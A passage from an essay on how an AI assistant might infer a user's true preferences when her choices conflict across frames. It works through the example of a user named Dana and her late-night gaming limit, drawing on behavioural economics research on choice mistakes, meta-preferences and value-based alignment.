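Endorsement after reflection comes closest to what we want to know, but someone has to decide what the reflection should include and how long it should last. A persuasive assistant could talk Dana into endorsing almost anything. Even if the assistant were neutral, an experiment could show only what she would say after reflecting, not that this answer should overrule her earlier one. Most people would accept that the later answer should win when she is choosing a pension, but perhaps not when she is deciding whether a joke is funny.

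The tests are more useful for rejecting an answer than for confirming one. If Dana changes her answer when the assistant unticks the box, and she disowns her first answer once she knows why she gave it, the assistant shouldn't rely on that first answer to lock her computer.

### Keeping only the comparisons that hold across frames

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a rule that does not require finding a true preference behind conflicting answers. In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), they describe each choice by its menu *X* and its frame *d*. A frame is any feature of the situation, such as the wording or the time of day, that may affect the choice but that the analyst considers irrelevant to how good the options are. Option *x* ranks above option *y* only if the person never chooses *y* when *x* is available:

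$$x \, P^{*} \, y \iff y \notin C(X, d) \ \text{ for every } (X, d) \text{ with } x, y \in X$$

Here *C*(*X*, *d*) is what the person chooses from menu *X* in frame *d*.

Suppose the assistant asks Dana to rank four settings for her game, once at breakfast and once at eleven at night.

| When it asks | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakfast | Hard stop at eleven | Warning before the last match | No limit | Hard stop at nine |
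| Eleven at night | No limit | Warning before the last match | Hard stop at eleven | Hard stop at nine |

If Dana always chooses the option she ranks highest, three of the six possible comparisons hold in both frames. She chooses each of the other settings over a hard stop at nine, so the assistant can rule out the hard stop without deciding which frame to trust. But it learns nothing about how to rank the remaining three, which is what it most needs to know. Carroll and colleagues' ParetoUD, which requires every version of a person to approve of an AI's influence, had a similar problem and often allowed the AI to do nothing.

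Bernheim and Rangel prove that, as long as the data cover every menu, this ranking has no cycles, so at least one option is always unbeaten. However, adding frames can only remove comparisons, so an assistant that tried fifty strange wordings might have none left. Agreement across frames can also mislead if all the frames share a flaw, for instance if every screen labels the early night "the healthy choice".

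The rule becomes more decisive if the analyst discards some choices. Bernheim and Rangel give the example of Americans in Britain who look left before stepping into the road, although the traffic comes from the right. They have misperceived their situation, as evidence about attention can show, and nobody would infer that they want to be hit by a car. Similarly, if Dana thinks it is ten when it is eleven, the assistant has a factual reason to ignore her answer and tell her the time.

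But suppose she knows what time it is, knows how tired she will be, and still wants to play. A designer might discard her answer because she is tempted. Edelman and colleagues object that a theory of preference can't determine which conditions should disqualify a choice, so the designer also has to judge what is good for people. The same data make a hard stop the best option if the designer discards what she says at eleven, and no limit the best option if the designer discards what she says at breakfast.

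### Letting people correct their own choices

Researchers can ask people which of their own choices were mistakes, instead of having an analyst decide. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) did this in *When Choices Are Mistakes* for six rules from the theory of rational choice. One rule is that adding or removing an option you don't choose should not affect your choice among the others. The philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser breaks this rule in a joke that Armstrong retells in *Learning (meta-)preferences*. Offered apple or blueberry pie, he orders apple, then switches to blueberry when the waitress tells him there is also cherry.

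In the main experiment, 110 people, mostly students, first decided whether they wanted each rule to make choices for them, with real money at stake. About 85% accepted any given rule. Only about 10% accepted its opposite, such as a rule that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer C to A, so people were not just agreeing with every rule they saw. They then chose between lotteries designed to make them break the rules. Those who had accepted a rule broke it about as often as those who had not. Finally, they saw each conflict on a single screen and could change their lottery choices, drop the rule, do both, or change nothing.

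| Rule | Changed choices to fit the rule | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six rules | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Unchosen options should not matter | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| If A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| The same question should get the same answer | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Choose the lottery with better chances of larger prizes | 29% | 21% | 49% |
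| Mixing a third lottery equally into both should not matter | 34% | 16% | 47% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the 47% as mistakes by people's own standards. People who had accepted one of the opposite rules and broken it changed their choices to fit the rule only 20% of the time and dropped the rule 35% of the time.

A later study, *Reconsidering mistakes* by Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), supports only part of this. They reanalysed the data and ran a new experiment with 451 people that focused on the rule about unchosen options. They confirmed that people want to follow the rules, but found evidence that people regard violations as mistakes only for that rule and the one about A, B and C. They suggest that people may not recognise a violation of a more demanding rule even when someone points it out.

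It is therefore hard to know why someone leaves a conflict alone. They may not understand it, or they may be tired. In one version of Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, people left 33% of conflicts alone at the first opportunity to revise and 65% at the last. Someone may also leave a conflict alone because they think breaking the rule is reasonable, a possibility that *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) discusses. The paper adds that such experiments involve some "education" or "preaching", so a revised choice may partly reflect what people learned to want during the experiment.

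Dana's assistant could ask whether she accepts the rule that a limit she sets at breakfast should hold at eleven that night unless something new comes up. It could also ask about the opposite rule, that whatever she wants at eleven should override the limit. If she accepted both, her answers would be little evidence of which one she prefers. If she accepted only the first, the assistant could show her the nights on which she lifted the limit and let her make the limit harder to lift, give up the rule, or change neither.

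Nielsen and Rehbeck assume that revised choices better reflect what people want to express, because people make them with more information. This is plausible for lotteries, which look much the same an hour later. But Dana could have the same information at breakfast and at eleven and still revise in opposite directions. An experiment could measure how much the timing matters, but whoever schedules the review would still have to decide which time is right.

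### Preferences about preferences

In *Learning (meta-)preferences*, Armstrong proposes that an AI should learn what people think of their own motives. It would start from the preferences that a person's behaviour reveals and remove only the effects of what that person regards as bias. People may disown an influence on their choices, such as prejudice or worry, or want their decisions to have a quality they often lack, such as consistency over time. Armstrong's first example is procrastination, since people put off tasks they would generally prefer to get on with.

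These meta-preferences can conflict too, so Armstrong allows for preferences about them. Suppose a polite guest takes the second-largest of three slices of cake to avoid seeming greedy. If the largest slice were missing, the guest would take the smallest. This breaks the same rule that Morgenbesser broke, but for a good reason. The guest might accept the rule in general and still endorse this exception. An AI that enforced every rule the guest accepted would then choose the wrong slice.

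This approach can be more precise than discarding everything Dana says late at night. Suppose she stayed up late five times, three because she lost track of time and two because a friend online was upset. If she disowns losing track of time but not keeping a friend company, the assistant should treat only the three nights as mistakes. It could then show her a clock during ordinary matches and leave her alone when a friend needs her.

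In Armstrong's simple version, higher-level preferences always overrule lower ones, although he acknowledges that some weighting may be needed. A vague wish to be more disciplined should probably not outweigh Dana's strong attachment to her friends. The AI also has to learn the meta-preferences by asking or observing, and its questions may affect the answers. Dana may well say yes if the assistant asks whether she wants to waste fewer evenings, but she may also say yes if it asks whether she wants to be there for her friends. Armstrong suggests relying on data the AI can't influence, such as the previous year's behaviour. But people leave most of their meta-preferences unsaid, so the AI may have to estimate what they would have endorsed if asked, and that estimate depends on which question it assumes they were asked.

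Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem implies that the designer still has to assume that what Dana says at breakfast about her motives should override what she does at night.

### Whether there is a rational self to find

In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argue that much of behavioural economics treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Economists then try to remove errors from people's preferences by working out what the inner agent would have chosen. Infante and colleagues object that psychology provides no evidence that such an agent exists.

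In one of their examples, a cafeteria customer takes cake when it is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is there. Economists often call this a mistake because they think the position of the food should not matter. But a customer with perfect attention, memory, reasoning and self-control might still feel more like eating cake when it is in front of him. He would be making no error of logic or fact, so removing his errors would not reveal which food he really prefers.

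Similarly, Dana might reason flawlessly both at breakfast and at eleven, and still care more about her friends when she can hear their voices. If so, there is no single real preference for the assistant to find.

The objection undermines the idea that once an AI has corrected people's false beliefs and faulty reasoning, a single consistent ranking must remain. People can still make mistakes. Dana can be wrong about the time, and people in the revision experiments changed some of their choices once they saw how the choices conflicted. The objection also leaves Bernheim and Rangel's basic rule intact, because the rule doesn't require consistent preferences behind the conflicting choices.

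Sugden's alternative is to judge arrangements by the opportunities they give people, whatever they turn out to want. An assistant built on this idea would let Dana set a limit and also let her lift it. It would not have to decide which of her wishes was authentic, but it would have to decide how easy the limit should be to lift. That choice would still favour one of her wishes, because she is more likely to play if she can lift the limit with one click than if she has to wait ten minutes.

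### Whether preferences are the right target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are the wrong thing to align an AI system with, partly because people build them from reasons and values. A preference ranks one option above another without including the reason, so it gives little guidance when the options change. If the assistant knew that Dana stays up playing the game because she values loyalty to her friends, it could infer that she would also want to hear about a friend's birthday. It couldn't infer this only from her choosing the game over sleep.

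Some values may also be impossible to measure on one scale. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone who must choose between staying in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may prefer neither option and still not find them equally good. If the options were equally good, an extra $100 for moving should decide the matter, but the person may be just as torn as before. A utility function can't represent this, because it assigns each option a single number, so either one option ranks higher or the two are tied.

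They accept that a single score works well enough for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people are usually willing to trade price against quality. For a general-purpose assistant, they propose aiming instead for the standards that a good assistant should meet. Such an assistant doesn't presume to know what someone wants, and it recognises that some choices are hard. It helps the person make an informed decision without claiming that one option is best. It lets the person's values develop without manipulating them, and it respects other people's interests.

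During exams, such an assistant might tell Dana what she would probably lose by staying up late again and what her friends are planning, and leave the decision to her. This is good advice for a conversation, but the assistant also needs a setting for nights when she says nothing, because the game will either stay open after eleven or close, even if neither is better.

Edelman and colleagues want AI systems to use what they call thick models of value, which record why something matters to a person and how it relates to their other values. They object that ordinary preference data mix values with addiction, fashion and social pressure. Someone who puts career before relationships looks the same in such data whether they are ambitious or merely giving in to pressure. Written principles leave too much open because they rely on words like "helpful". If a student asks for the answers to a take-home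 exam, an AI could provide them, refuse or explain the concepts, and defend any of these as helpful.

Edelman and colleagues describe one method, moral graph elicitation, in which a language model interviews people about what to pay attention to in a difficult choice. In one case, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks ChatGPT for help. The interview tries to find out what people would consider when deciding how to respond, such as whether the words are kind or supportive. Without it, they might just answer with slogans like "pro-life" or "pro-choice". The method counts something as a value only if people use it to make choices and don't want it merely as a means to something else. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical and have few implementations.

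One could reply that an AI must learn any such standard from what people say and do, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues largely agree. They point out that people who compare a chatbot's answers during RLHF usually judge which one is more helpful or truthful, not which one they personally want. On this view, the system learns a standard from these comparisons, and society must decide what the standard should be. But people's answers can still depend on the questions. If people copy an interviewer's suggestions about the tone of sports news, they may also copy its suggestions about what kindness requires. The designers also decide what counts as a value, for example by excluding slogans.

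The change of target does affect what designers ask and whom they ask. They could ask a thousand people in advance whether an assistant should ever refuse to reopen a game and how long it may make someone wait, so Dana's mood at eleven would not affect the result. Researchers could then check whether the answers changed with the wording of the questions or after people heard the arguments. But the majority might approve of a lock that Dana would hate, and no survey can establish how much her answer should count against theirs.
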